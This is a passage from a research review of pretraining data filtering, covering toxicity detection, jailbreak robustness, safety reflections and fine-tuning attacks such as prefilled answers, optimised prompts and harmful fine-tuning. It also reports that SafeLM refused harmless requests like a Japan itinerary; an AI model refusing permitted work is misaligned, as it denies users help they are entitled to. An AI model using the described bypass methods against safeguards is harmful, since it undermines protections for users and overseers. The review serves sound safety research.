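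To measure production, the researchers had each model write 25 continuations of every prompt and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. To measure identification, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from three collections of offensive or hateful text and tested it on unseen examples. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The identification column averages four tests because one collection supplied two.

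| Documents removed | Text left | Harmless prompts with toxic output | Toxic prompts with toxic output | Identification (AUC) | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | 90.1% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | 81.1% | 88.1% | –0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | 87.5% | –1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 87.3% | –2.0% |
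| Above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | 84.3% | –2.7% |

The ability to identify toxic text and the ability to produce it both fell as the filter became stricter, but production fell much faster. The filter at 0.5 cut the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic output by more than a quarter and lowered identification by 1.6 points, a trade-off a developer might well accept.

The strictest filter lowered the model's average score by 4.6 points, mostly because of DynaHate, a collection designed to fool classifiers. The model lost 6.9 and 8.6 points on the two DynaHate tests, but only 1.8 and 0.9 on the others. Subtlety alone can't explain the difference, because ToxiGen, where the loss was smallest, also consists largely of implicit abuse.

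The strictest filter also removed 39% of the training text, so the model might have become worse at identification because it had less to learn from. Other results in the same study make this unlikely. A filter for low-quality writing removed more than half of C4 and improved identification. Removing all the code and mathematics from a second collection, the Pile, took out 19% of the text and made almost no difference. Removing the books, which Perspective had rated as the most toxic part of the Pile, took out only 7% but lowered identification by 1.3%.

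The researchers accept that the loss of text may explain the weaker question answering. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) supports this with much smaller models. Removing toxic sentences slightly lowered their general performance, by the same amount as removing an equal number of harmless sentences.

The researchers trained only one model for each filter, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. They also used Perspective both to choose which documents to remove and to evaluate the output, which probably makes the filter look more effective than it is.

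The model trained with the inverse filter had the best score on every identification test and also produced the most toxic text. The researchers concluded that developers should prioritise a model's ability to identify toxic text during pretraining and curb its production of such text afterwards. This advice works only if a model trained on more abuse is no harder to control later. The researchers did not test this.

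### Adding text from 4chan

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tests whether a model trained on clean data can recognise harm. The researchers took a fixed amount of text from C4, which they treated as clean, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of racist and sexist remarks. They made mixtures containing 0% to 25% 4chan text, in steps of five percentage points. On each mixture they trained two models of the Olmo-1B design, which has about a billion parameters.

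The amount of clean text stayed the same, so a loss of clean text could not explain any harm to the models. But the models given more 4chan were also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion, so the researchers compared models after equal amounts of training text. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan to 32.8% with 20% 4chan. Guessing would give 25%, so all of these models had little general knowledge.

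The researchers showed each model four worked examples and then asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether a text from ToxiGen was toxic. Accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan text in the training data. This result agrees with the earlier study. The test is also closer to what a chatbot has to do, since it involves no fine-tuning.

### What probes found inside the models

Researchers also use linear probes to detect a property of a text, such as toxicity, from the numbers inside a language model. These are the simple classifiers that OpenAI used to weight its images. If a probe does well, the model represents the property in a form that is easy to separate from everything else.

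Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The researchers trained a probe on each head, using 8,960 human-labelled texts from ToxiGen and holding back a fifth of them for testing. Average accuracy was slightly higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on none (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points). However, the 4chan model also had more heads with especially accurate probes, which are the heads a developer would use to steer it.

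Among the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, the researchers counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. The clean model's list includes "Gay" and the 4chan model's list includes "Jews". The probes may therefore detect mentions of groups that abuse often targets, as well as abuse itself.

### Entanglement

The researchers' explanation for these results is that a model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of a feature as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other feature. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, then

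$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

The absolute value matters because two directions that point exactly opposite ways are as hard to change independently as two that coincide.

Suppose a model represents three features, toxicity, politics and sport, in two dimensions. If their directions are at 0°, 120° and 240°, the cosine between any two is –0.5, and every feature has an entanglement of 0.5. No arrangement of three directions in a plane has a lower maximum entanglement. But if toxicity is at 90°, politics at 10° and sport at –10°, toxicity has an entanglement of $|\cos 80°|=0.17$, and the other two have $\cos 20°=0.94$.

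In the second arrangement, pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity moves it only 0.17 units along the politics direction. If toxicity and politics had been the squeezed pair, the same push would have moved it 0.94 units and made the model worse at discussing politics.

To test whether rare features are more entangled, the researchers trained toy models with four dimensions on twelve short repeating sequences, some of which they made rare. The rare sequences were more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell sharply towards the others' average of about 0.8 as the researchers added more examples of them. By analogy, a model that has read little abuse should represent toxicity in a direction that toxicity shares with something else.

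This remains an analogy, because the researchers measured entanglement only in the toy models. For Olmo-1B they measured probe accuracy, which can rise even if the directions overlap just as much as before.

### Toxicity before and after suppression

If training on 4chan text gives a model a more separate representation of toxicity, suppressing toxicity afterwards should work better and do less damage. The researchers tested four suppression methods, which were prompting, steering, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Prompting put an instruction to be respectful and unbiased before the text. Steering shifted the activity of the 30 attention heads with the most accurate probes away from toxicity while the model wrote.

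Each cell gives the result for the model trained on no 4chan data, then for the model trained on 10%. Perspective scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100, for prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic text. Loss is the model's error in predicting ordinary web text, so a rise means general damage to the model.

| Suppression | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
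|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

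Without suppression, the model whose training data included 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With any of the suppression methods applied to both, it was less toxic. The DPO result is the most useful to a developer, because DPO is a common method and the two models ended with nearly the same loss.

The steering results look better than they are because strong steering badly damaged the 4chan model, raising its perplexity from about 14 to 25. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, which gave similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). The 4chan model was then much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, the 4chan model compared better on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 20.1 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model scored 20.4 at a loss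 of 2.72.

### Why more 4chan stops helping

With more than 10% 4chan data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed lower than in the steered clean model. The pattern was similar with DPO. On RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity after DPO was 29.7 with no 4chan data, 19.9 with 5%, 13.0 with 10%, 13.2 with 15% and 16.0 with 20%.

The researchers don't establish why, but two opposing effects would produce this curve. Each addition of 4chan data makes the base model more toxic, so suppression has more to remove. But the added data probably stops improving the model's representation of toxicity at some point. In the toy experiment, the entanglement of a rare feature fell quickly, then levelled off once the feature was about as common as the others. After that point, more abusive text would make the model more likely to write abuse without making toxicity much easier to separate from other features.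 The researchers also used the same number of heads and the same three strength settings to steer every model, rather than steering the more toxic ones more strongly.

The best proportion would then depend on the model, the data and the method of suppression. The researchers tell developers to find it by experiment.

### Other explanations for the 4chan result

4chan differs from C4 in much more than toxicity. Its posts are short, informal arguments full of slang, often about the same minorities as ToxiGen's texts. A model trained on 4chan might become better at judging ToxiGen because it has read more conversation about those groups. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a Gemini model to rewrite messages from the same 4chan collection, removing the abuse and keeping any useful information. Training one model on the original messages and another on the rewritten ones would separate the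 effect of toxicity from that of subject and style.

*A Pretrainer's Guide* is less open to this objection because it filtered documents out of a single collection instead of adding a new source. Filtering can still change the mix of subjects, but the two studies have different weaknesses and both found that training on toxic text makes a model better at identifying it. Only the 4chan experiment supports the claim that such training also makes toxicity easier to suppress.

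That experiment also skips the range that matters most to developers, since the smallest share of 4chan data it added was 5%. In the version of C4 used for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, only about 5% of the text scored above 0.9 on Perspective, and about 2% scored above 0.95. A developer deciding whether to filter a web crawl is usually choosing between almost no clear abuse and a few per cent, rather than 10%.

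The fine-tuning and DPO hardly improved the clean model, but they used general instruction and preference data, not data aimed at toxicity. DPO more than halved GPT-2's toxicity score in Lee and colleagues' experiment, so better-targeted training might narrow the gap between the clean model and the 4chan one. Nobody knows whether the gap would persist in a model hundreds of times larger, whose training data would contain far more abuse in absolute terms even after filtering.

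### Learning about harm from rewritten text

The closest later experiment suggests that a model can learn to recognise harm without reading it in its original form. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful passages to keep the information and explain the danger, and turned the worst ones into examples of refusal. In some models they also inserted a tag that marked text as potentially unsafe. They added this material from the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or not at all.

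A probe could separate safe from unsafe web pages more cleanly when the models began receiving tagged or otherwise modified harmful text earlier in training. The effect was unsurprisingly clearest with tags, since they directly label which text is harmful. The models trained only on safe text were the least safe before post-training. Developers may therefore have an alternative to deleting abusive text or leaving it unchanged.

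These findings may not extend to dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that models learned to refuse medical questions better after token-level filtering removed medical text. EleutherAI suspects that the benefits of bad data apply only to propensities such as toxicity.

### Leaving recognition to another model

A developer can also filter the main model's data strictly and use a separate classifier to recognise harm. The removed documents would be good training data for the classifier. Mendu and colleagues trained HarmFormer, which only classifies text, on about 253,000 labelled web pages. Using a separate classifier avoids the trade-off when the developer runs both models, but not in an open-weight release.

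Classifiers also disagree about what is harmful. Friedrich and colleagues ran four image-safety classifiers on 1.5 million real photographs from MONET. Individually, they flagged 0.94%, 1.07%, 1.18% and 3.38% of the photographs, and 6.1% were flagged by at least one. The individual rates add up to 6.57%, so at most about 8% of the flagged photographs were flagged by more than one classifier. MONET's builders had already removed the clearest cases, leaving the borderline ones that classifiers find hardest. Even so, developers who relied on different classifiers would get very different filters.

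### Models that link pictures and text

For images, the evidence comes mostly from altering CLIP after training. Safe-CLIP is a version fine-tuned to treat unsafe captions and images as if they were safe ones. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the original CLIP and with the paper's own model, HySAC, trained to keep safe and unsafe material in separate regions. Given an unsafe caption and a pool of safe and unsafe images, CLIP ranked the matching unsafe image first 68.4% of the time, Safe-CLIP 47.7% and HySAC 81.1%.

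Safe-CLIP's low score is partly intentional, since its developers trained it to return a safe image instead of an unsafe one. But this makes it less useful to a moderator who needs to find unsafe pictures. HySAC's advantage was also much smaller in a test of classifying pictures from mixed sources as safe or unsafe. It got 78.9% right, compared with 77.8% for the best existing classifier, a difference of about five pictures out of 442.

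The damage seems to depend on how the fine-tuning redirects unsafe concepts. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) attributes much of the loss in general accuracy to forcing each unsafe concept towards a fixed safe target. Redirecting each concept to the most similar safe one instead recovered up to 8.0% of accuracy compared with earlier methods.

None of this tests whether filtering before training makes a model worse at recognising harmful pictures. *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025) removed 7,531 toxic image-text pairs from the pretraining data for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and published the cleaned set. Someone could train LLaVA on the original and cleaned data and compare how well the two resulting models recognise harm. But LLaVA processes images with a ready-made CLIP model that learned from unfiltered pictures, so a proper test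 would also require filtering CLIP's training data.

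## How filtered language models respond to jailbreaks

Filtering material about crime or abuse out of a language model's training data could leave the model with less harmful information to give someone who gets past its refusals. But it may also make those refusals easier to get past, because the model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on web text prepared in several ways, then gave the models nearly the same refusal training. One model was trained only on safe text. Others were also trained on text that an AI model had written to teach them about harm. The experiment therefore gives separate results for deleting harmful text and for replacing it.

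### How the researchers changed the text

The web pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection selected for educational value, so even the unmodified version probably contained less abuse than an ordinary crawl. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a sample of the pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers trained a fast classifier on these scores. A mid-sized Qwen model also scored pages, using the same instructions as GPT-4o-mini. Each page got the higher of its two scores, which reduces the number of harmful pages missed but flags more harmless ones.

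The simplest change was to keep only text that scored 0. This strict filter seems to have removed ordinary history as well as abuse. One page the team considered unsafe showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, and explained that people used to buy such postcards as souvenirs.

To avoid losing such information, the team had a Llama model rewrite text with scores of 1 to 3, adding context about why the material was sensitive. The model used 12 formats, from podcasts to classroom lessons, and produced about 100 billion tokens. The postcard page became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The excerpt in the paper mentions neither Duluth nor 1920, so rewriting can also lose facts.

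The team turned text with scores of 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The model therefore trained on refusals throughout pretraining instead of only afterwards. The team then turned these dialogues into moral education articles, written in the style of an educational website, about why the behaviour is wrong.

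The last change was to tag harmful passages by inserting a special marker at about 5% of positions, chosen at random. The team never put the marker in safe text. A model trained this way still trains on harmful passages, but learns to predict the marker in them.

A steering method called SafeBeam uses this expectation while the model writes an answer, extending several candidate answers at once. For each candidate $y$, it computes $p(\text{tag}\mid y)$, the probability that the model would produce the marker next. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities, then keeps the most fluent of the rest. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.30, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01, SafeBeam discards the first two, even if they would otherwise have ranked highest. Because it compares the candidates only with each other, two still pass this step when all four are harmful.

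Like Safe Latent Diffusion, SafeBeam is a form of suppression that works only if the model has learned what it should avoid.

### Before and after training on mathematics

The refusal training mixed general conversations with examples from two safety collections. Models that had learned the tag in pretraining also saw some tagged harmful answers at this stage. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rate at each stage. "Safety pretraining" means the safe text plus the added material.

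| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After refusal training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The first row comes from a different test, because a base model doesn't reliably follow requests. The researchers gave it the beginnings of harmful texts and checked whether it continued them.

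A developer who tested the models straight after refusal training would have seen almost no difference between them. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems then undid much of the refusal training, and the differences from pretraining returned. Maini and colleagues call the increase for the safety-pretrained models marginal, which understates a rise from 0.7% to 23.0%. Still, 23.0% is well below 38.8%, and the developer didn't need to know what a customer would later fine-tune the model on to get that improvement.

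These figures measure how well the models keep refusing harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. The requests came from standard collections of harmful instructions and asked for harm openly, so the results don't show how the models would respond to a prompt designed to get round a refusal.

### Deletion alone and deletion with added text

Maini and colleagues also added the changes one at a time and repeated the test after mathematics.

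| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.8% | |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | –10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | –8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% | –2.1 |
| Plus tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% | –14.7 |

Deletion alone made the model slightly worse at refusing. The researchers attribute this to the model being unable to learn how to respond to unsafe patterns it has never seen. That fits the finding that models trained on some 4chan posts were easier to detoxify. But deleting everything above a score of 0 also removes a lot of harmless writing about sensitive subjects, which may have contributed too.

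All of the improvement came from the material the researchers added. Of this material, rewritten text lowered the rate most, followed by refusal dialogues. The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but its numbers don't support this. The paper's text gives the rate after moral education as 20.0%, while two of its charts give 23.0%. Even the lower figure would mean a fall of only 5.1 points.

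Every model in the table trained on rewritten text or refusal dialogues also had the original harmful text deleted or tagged. Nobody trained a model on the unmodified text plus the refusal dialogues, and such a model might have done as well as the one at 25.1%, or better. So the experiment is good evidence for adding refusals to pretraining, but it doesn't show whether deleting harmful text is still worthwhile once they are added.

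The final step changes both the data and how the model generates text. Putting the tags into the pretraining data clearly helped. The attack success rate after training on mathematics was about 8% with the tags in from the start, compared with about 30% when the team added them only in post-training. For an open-weight release, the 23.0% rate without SafeBeam is a better guide than the 8.3% rate with it, because users can leave SafeBeam out.

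A follow-up by Sam and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original study, confirms that deletion with added text works better than deletion alone. They varied when the added text entered pretraining. With ordinary generation, the models that received it about a fifth of the way through were the most robust after further training on mathematics. The comparison had no model trained on unmodified text, so it can't show that deletion alone is worse than doing nothing.

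The follow-up also measured general knowledge. On TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, the model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of questions correctly, while the model that received the added text from the start answered 12.7%. Their average scores over seven tests were much closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%. Rewriting may therefore preserve a fair amount of factual knowledge that deletion loses, despite cases like the Duluth postcard.

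Models that got the added text earlier were also trained on more of it, which complicates comparisons of timing. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of added text, so amount alone can't explain their results.

### What happened with real jailbreak prompts

EleutherAI retested two models from *Safety Pretraining*, a standard one and one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Both had been through refusal training and scored about the same on general tests. The attacks included prompts containing examples of harmful requests and compliant answers, prompts optimised by a program, direct interference with the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning on harmful answers. GPT-4o graded the responses to 250 harmful requests for willingness and usefulness.

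On average, the filtered models were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the standard ones, but substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples. Neither group was very vulnerable to the optimised prompts or to interference with its internal activity, even after EleutherAI tried to tune those attacks.

The result for prompts with examples is the clearest sign that filtering can weaken a model's defences. A possible reason is that the examples supply what the filter removed by showing what a compliant answer looks like, and a model that learned little about harm in pretraining may be less likely to avoid that pattern. The result also fits EleutherAI's distinction between knowledge and propensities.

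In the same retest, EleutherAI tried two suppression methods on both the standard and the filtered model. Circuit breaking, which redirects the internal activity associated with harmful text, was effective. Fine-tuning the models on harmful answers rewritten to be plausible but wrong largely failed. For this kind of harm, a developer would have gained more from circuit breaking than from the filter. The models were small, however, and EleutherAI warns against assuming that the findings apply to large ones.

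Sam and colleagues also tested each model with prompts optimised against it. With ordinary generation, these prompts worked about equally well whether the model had trained on the added text from the start, from partway through or not at all. The added text helped only in combination with SafeBeam, and it helped most when introduced after 20% or 60% of the pretraining tokens. Rewriting and refusal dialogues may therefore make refusals last longer under harmless fine-tuning without making them harder to defeat with a well-designed prompt.

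*Beyond Safe Data* reports a similar weakness in SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released. SafeLM refused nearly all direct requests, but often complied when an attacker had optimised the prompt or written the first few characters of the answer. The paper's comparison of SafeLM with other models is rough, because SafeLM was trained on about six times as much text and had different post-training.

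SafeLM also refused some plainly harmless requests. It declined to write a Shakespearean-style travel itinerary for Japan, and to help with a nappy advertisement, saying it could not promote children's products. It gave helpful responses to 88.7% of 300 ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for a standard model. Maini and colleagues had found no such drop in their test of 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics, although they acknowledge in their introduction that refusing too much makes the model modestly less helpful. Developers who add refusals to pretraining should test the model on everyday requests as well as borderline ones.

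### When a model can work out what the filter removed

When a filtered model trained on real web text fails, it is hard to tell why, because nobody knows everything in its training data. *Beyond Safe Data* therefore also describes an artificial world in which invented drugs cause invented health effects, some of them dangerous. The researchers trained very small models (135 million parameters) on simple statements about this world.

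The researchers treated statements that go from a drug to its effect ("drug B leads to heart failure") as harmless, even when the effect was dangerous, because patients need to know about side effects. They treated statements that go from a dangerous effect to a drug as harmful, because these answer someone looking for a way to cause that effect. After post-training, every model refused direct requests for drugs that cause dangerous effects.

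The table gives the share of harmful questions that the models answered correctly under attack. In one test, the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer. In the other, they first fine-tuned the model on harmless statements.

| Treatment of the pretraining text | Answer begun by the attacker | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Delete harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite harmful statements with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
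| Delete every mention of a dangerous effect | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Delete harmful statements and add safety reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

After the researchers deleted the harmful statements from the training data, the models could still infer the deleted information from descriptions of side effects. To prevent this, the researchers had to delete those descriptions too. Image generators can similarly combine two permitted concepts into a forbidden picture.

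That stricter filter lowered the score on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Those questions included some about dangerous side effects, a topic the filter was designed to remove. If the three types of harmless question counted equally and the model had scored the same on each, losing one type completely would have cut the score to about 49%. The missing material on side effects could therefore explain the drop without wider damage to the model. A developer would still have to decide whether a medical model without this information is of any use.

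Rewriting did worse than deletion here, although it did much better in the experiment by Maini and colleagues, which measured something different. In the artificial world, an attack succeeded only if the model named the right drug. A sentence warning that a drug causes heart failure still names the drug, so rewriting is a poor way to keep that information from a model. Maini and colleagues measured whether a model went along with harmful requests, and reading explanations of why such requests are harmful could plausibly make it less willing to do so.

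### Safety reflections

The last row of the table shows the method that *Beyond Safe Data* proposes, which inserts short verdicts called safety reflections into the training text. The researchers split each document into passages of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier judge each one as safe or unsafe, with a category such as violence for unsafe passages. They placed each verdict after its passage and added an end-of-text marker after unsafe verdicts, so that the model would learn to stop there.

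They inserted the same verdicts into the post-training answers, so the finished model judges its own answer every few sentences and can stop partway through, even if an attacker wrote the opening. Maini and colleagues' tags work less well as a judgement on what the model has just written because they appear at random places, sometimes before the harmful words.

To test the method on real text, the researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They added reflections to pretraining, post-training, both or neither. The table shows the share of attacks that produced an answer GPT-5.4-mini judged harmful. The last two columns use different sets of harmful requests.

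| Where the reflections appeared | Answer begun by the attacker | Optimised prompts, DirectHarm4 | Optimised prompts, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Most of the protection came from post-training. When the attacker wrote the start of the model's answer, reflections in post-training alone achieved about four-fifths of the total reduction in successful attacks. Reflections in pretraining alone gave no protection, and on AdvBench the model did much worse with them than without. The researchers think the habit of reflecting didn't carry over because pretraining text differs from conversations. Once post-training had reinforced the habit, though, reflections in pretraining more than halved the remaining successful attacks in two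 of the three tests.

Part of the benefit came from recognizing unsafe responses better. The model with reflections in both stages identified 91.2% of them, compared with 80.4% for the model that had reflections only in post-training, though it also raised slightly more false alarms. Reflections worked better when they were more frequent. In smaller models, attacks in which the attacker wrote the start of the answer succeeded 21.2% of the time with a reflection every 100 words and 39.4% of the time with one every 300.

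Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even when the test has the same name. On the completion test that Maini and colleagues devised for base models, the standard model in *Beyond Safe Data* had an attack success rate of 9.9%, while Maini and colleagues' own standard model, which was the same size and also trained on FineWeb-Edu, had a rate of 44.1%. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Without reflections, 89.9% of the optimised prompts from DirectHarm4 got past the model's refusals, but only 21.2% produced a harmful answer, because models this small often give irrelevant or incoherent replies.

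The reflections also seemed to survive fine-tuning, though the researchers took steps to help preserve them. They assumed that the developer keeps the weights private and lets customers fine-tune the model through a service. Before fine-tuning each model, they added about 30 examples from its post-training data, which included refusals, to the customer's data. For the model with reflections, they also changed the template around each request so that every answer had to open with a verdict.

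With this help, the model with reflections had an attack success rate of 0% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. The standard model and SafeLM also received the 30 examples, but their rates both exceeded 75% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. SafeBeam lowered SafeLM's rate only to somewhat over 60%.

When the researchers removed both the extra examples and the changed template, the rates for the model with reflections rose to 20.75% after mathematics and 79.5% after harmful answers. Users of an open-weight model could leave out both measures.

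## Whether fine-tuning brings the removed material back

It takes very little fine-tuning to undo refusal training. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, harmless mathematics problems were enough. Safeguards built specifically to withstand fine-tuning have not lasted much longer. EleutherAI reviewed earlier attacks on them and found that several hundred steps or fewer consistently undid them. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after a small batch of examples.)

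Filtering should withstand fine-tuning for longer than suppression, because an attacker has to teach the model new material instead of reviving what it has already learned. EleutherAI tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using far more fine-tuning than was used in the studies it had reviewed.

### Removing biology papers from 550 billion tokens

The researchers wanted models with little knowledge of biological weapons. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion more in a final stage with extra science and question-answering text. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and were trained on the same number of tokens.

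The full filter has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a Llama model extracted from 15,231 papers on the unwanted subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the data, as about 92% of the pretraining documents did. The rest go to a classifier, which removes those that score above a threshold. Building and running both stages took 0.83% of the computing used for training.

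The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Adding the classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, reduced the share removed to 0.94%. The classifier therefore rated about eight in nine of the documents that the strong filter removed as more likely harmless than not. A weaker filter treated the pretraining text the same way as the strong filter, but in the final stage it kept documents that the classifier judged harmless.

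| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing scores 25% on all three tests. The first column leaves out 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models could answer them from the options alone. On the full set, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. For the second column, the researchers presented each of the four answers separately after the question and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability.

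When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because they could still rule out implausible options. The strong filter lowered general knowledge scores by 1.7 points, and the weaker one barely changed them.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

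EleutherAI then fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject. The filtered models' scores rose but were still below the unfiltered model's at the end. Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model, failed far sooner. The researchers reported that filtering outperformed such methods by more than a factor of ten.

Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. This is what we would expect if suppression leaves an ability in place, as Jain and colleagues found in much simpler models. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident.

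In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one run of this attack would cost about $50 in computing. EleutherAI accepts that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could easily continue for several thousand.

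Its researchers expect data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to collect than this harmless substitute. That is plausible, but they did not test how well an attack works with cheaper or less expert data, so it is unknown how much of the $200,000 an attacker would need to spend.

### Information supplied in the prompt

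A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it if the prompt contains it. To measure this, EleutherAI had Claude write 1,000 difficult questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Models with circuit breaking did not, because that method disrupts how a model processes any text on the subject, including text in the prompt.

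The two methods work well together. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to direct interference with its internal activity. But no defence or combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that came with the abstract.

How serious this is depends on where the missing information comes from. EleutherAI points out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help. That argument is weaker for an agent that can find and combine many papers by itself. This weakness of filtering could also be useful for a closed-weight model, because a company could keep the sensitive papers in a separate database and connect it to the model only for users it has vetted.

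The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology instead of only leaving them ignorant of the subject. They had Claude rewrite the papers with plausible errors and added the rewritten versions to the final training stage. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and the models' scores rose on some tests. The false papers may have made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, and so better at guessing which answer looked right.

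### Filtering words instead of documents

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes similar experiments with medicine as the unwanted subject and models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers compared removing whole documents with two ways of filtering individual tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In token removal, a placeholder replaces these tokens, so the model never sees them.

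The researchers expressed the damage to medical knowledge as lost computing. Let $L(C)$ be the error on medical text that an unfiltered model reaches with a computing budget $C$. If a filtered model trained with the same budget has an error of $\ell$, the slowdown is

$$\frac{C}{L^{-1}(\ell)}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing.

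These ratios make the change in the model's predictions sound larger than it is, because error falls slowly as computing grows. If each tenfold increase in computing cut error by 10%, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean an error about 50% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown an error about 17% higher. The test scores are easier to interpret. The models with token filtering did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine.

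The researchers then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as accurately as the unfiltered model did. They also fine-tuned a model protected by RMU, a suppression method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on a chosen subject. For the largest models, token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning text to undo as RMU, and loss masking took 3 times as much. Document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than in EleutherAI's experiment.

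### Learning to refuse an unfamiliar subject

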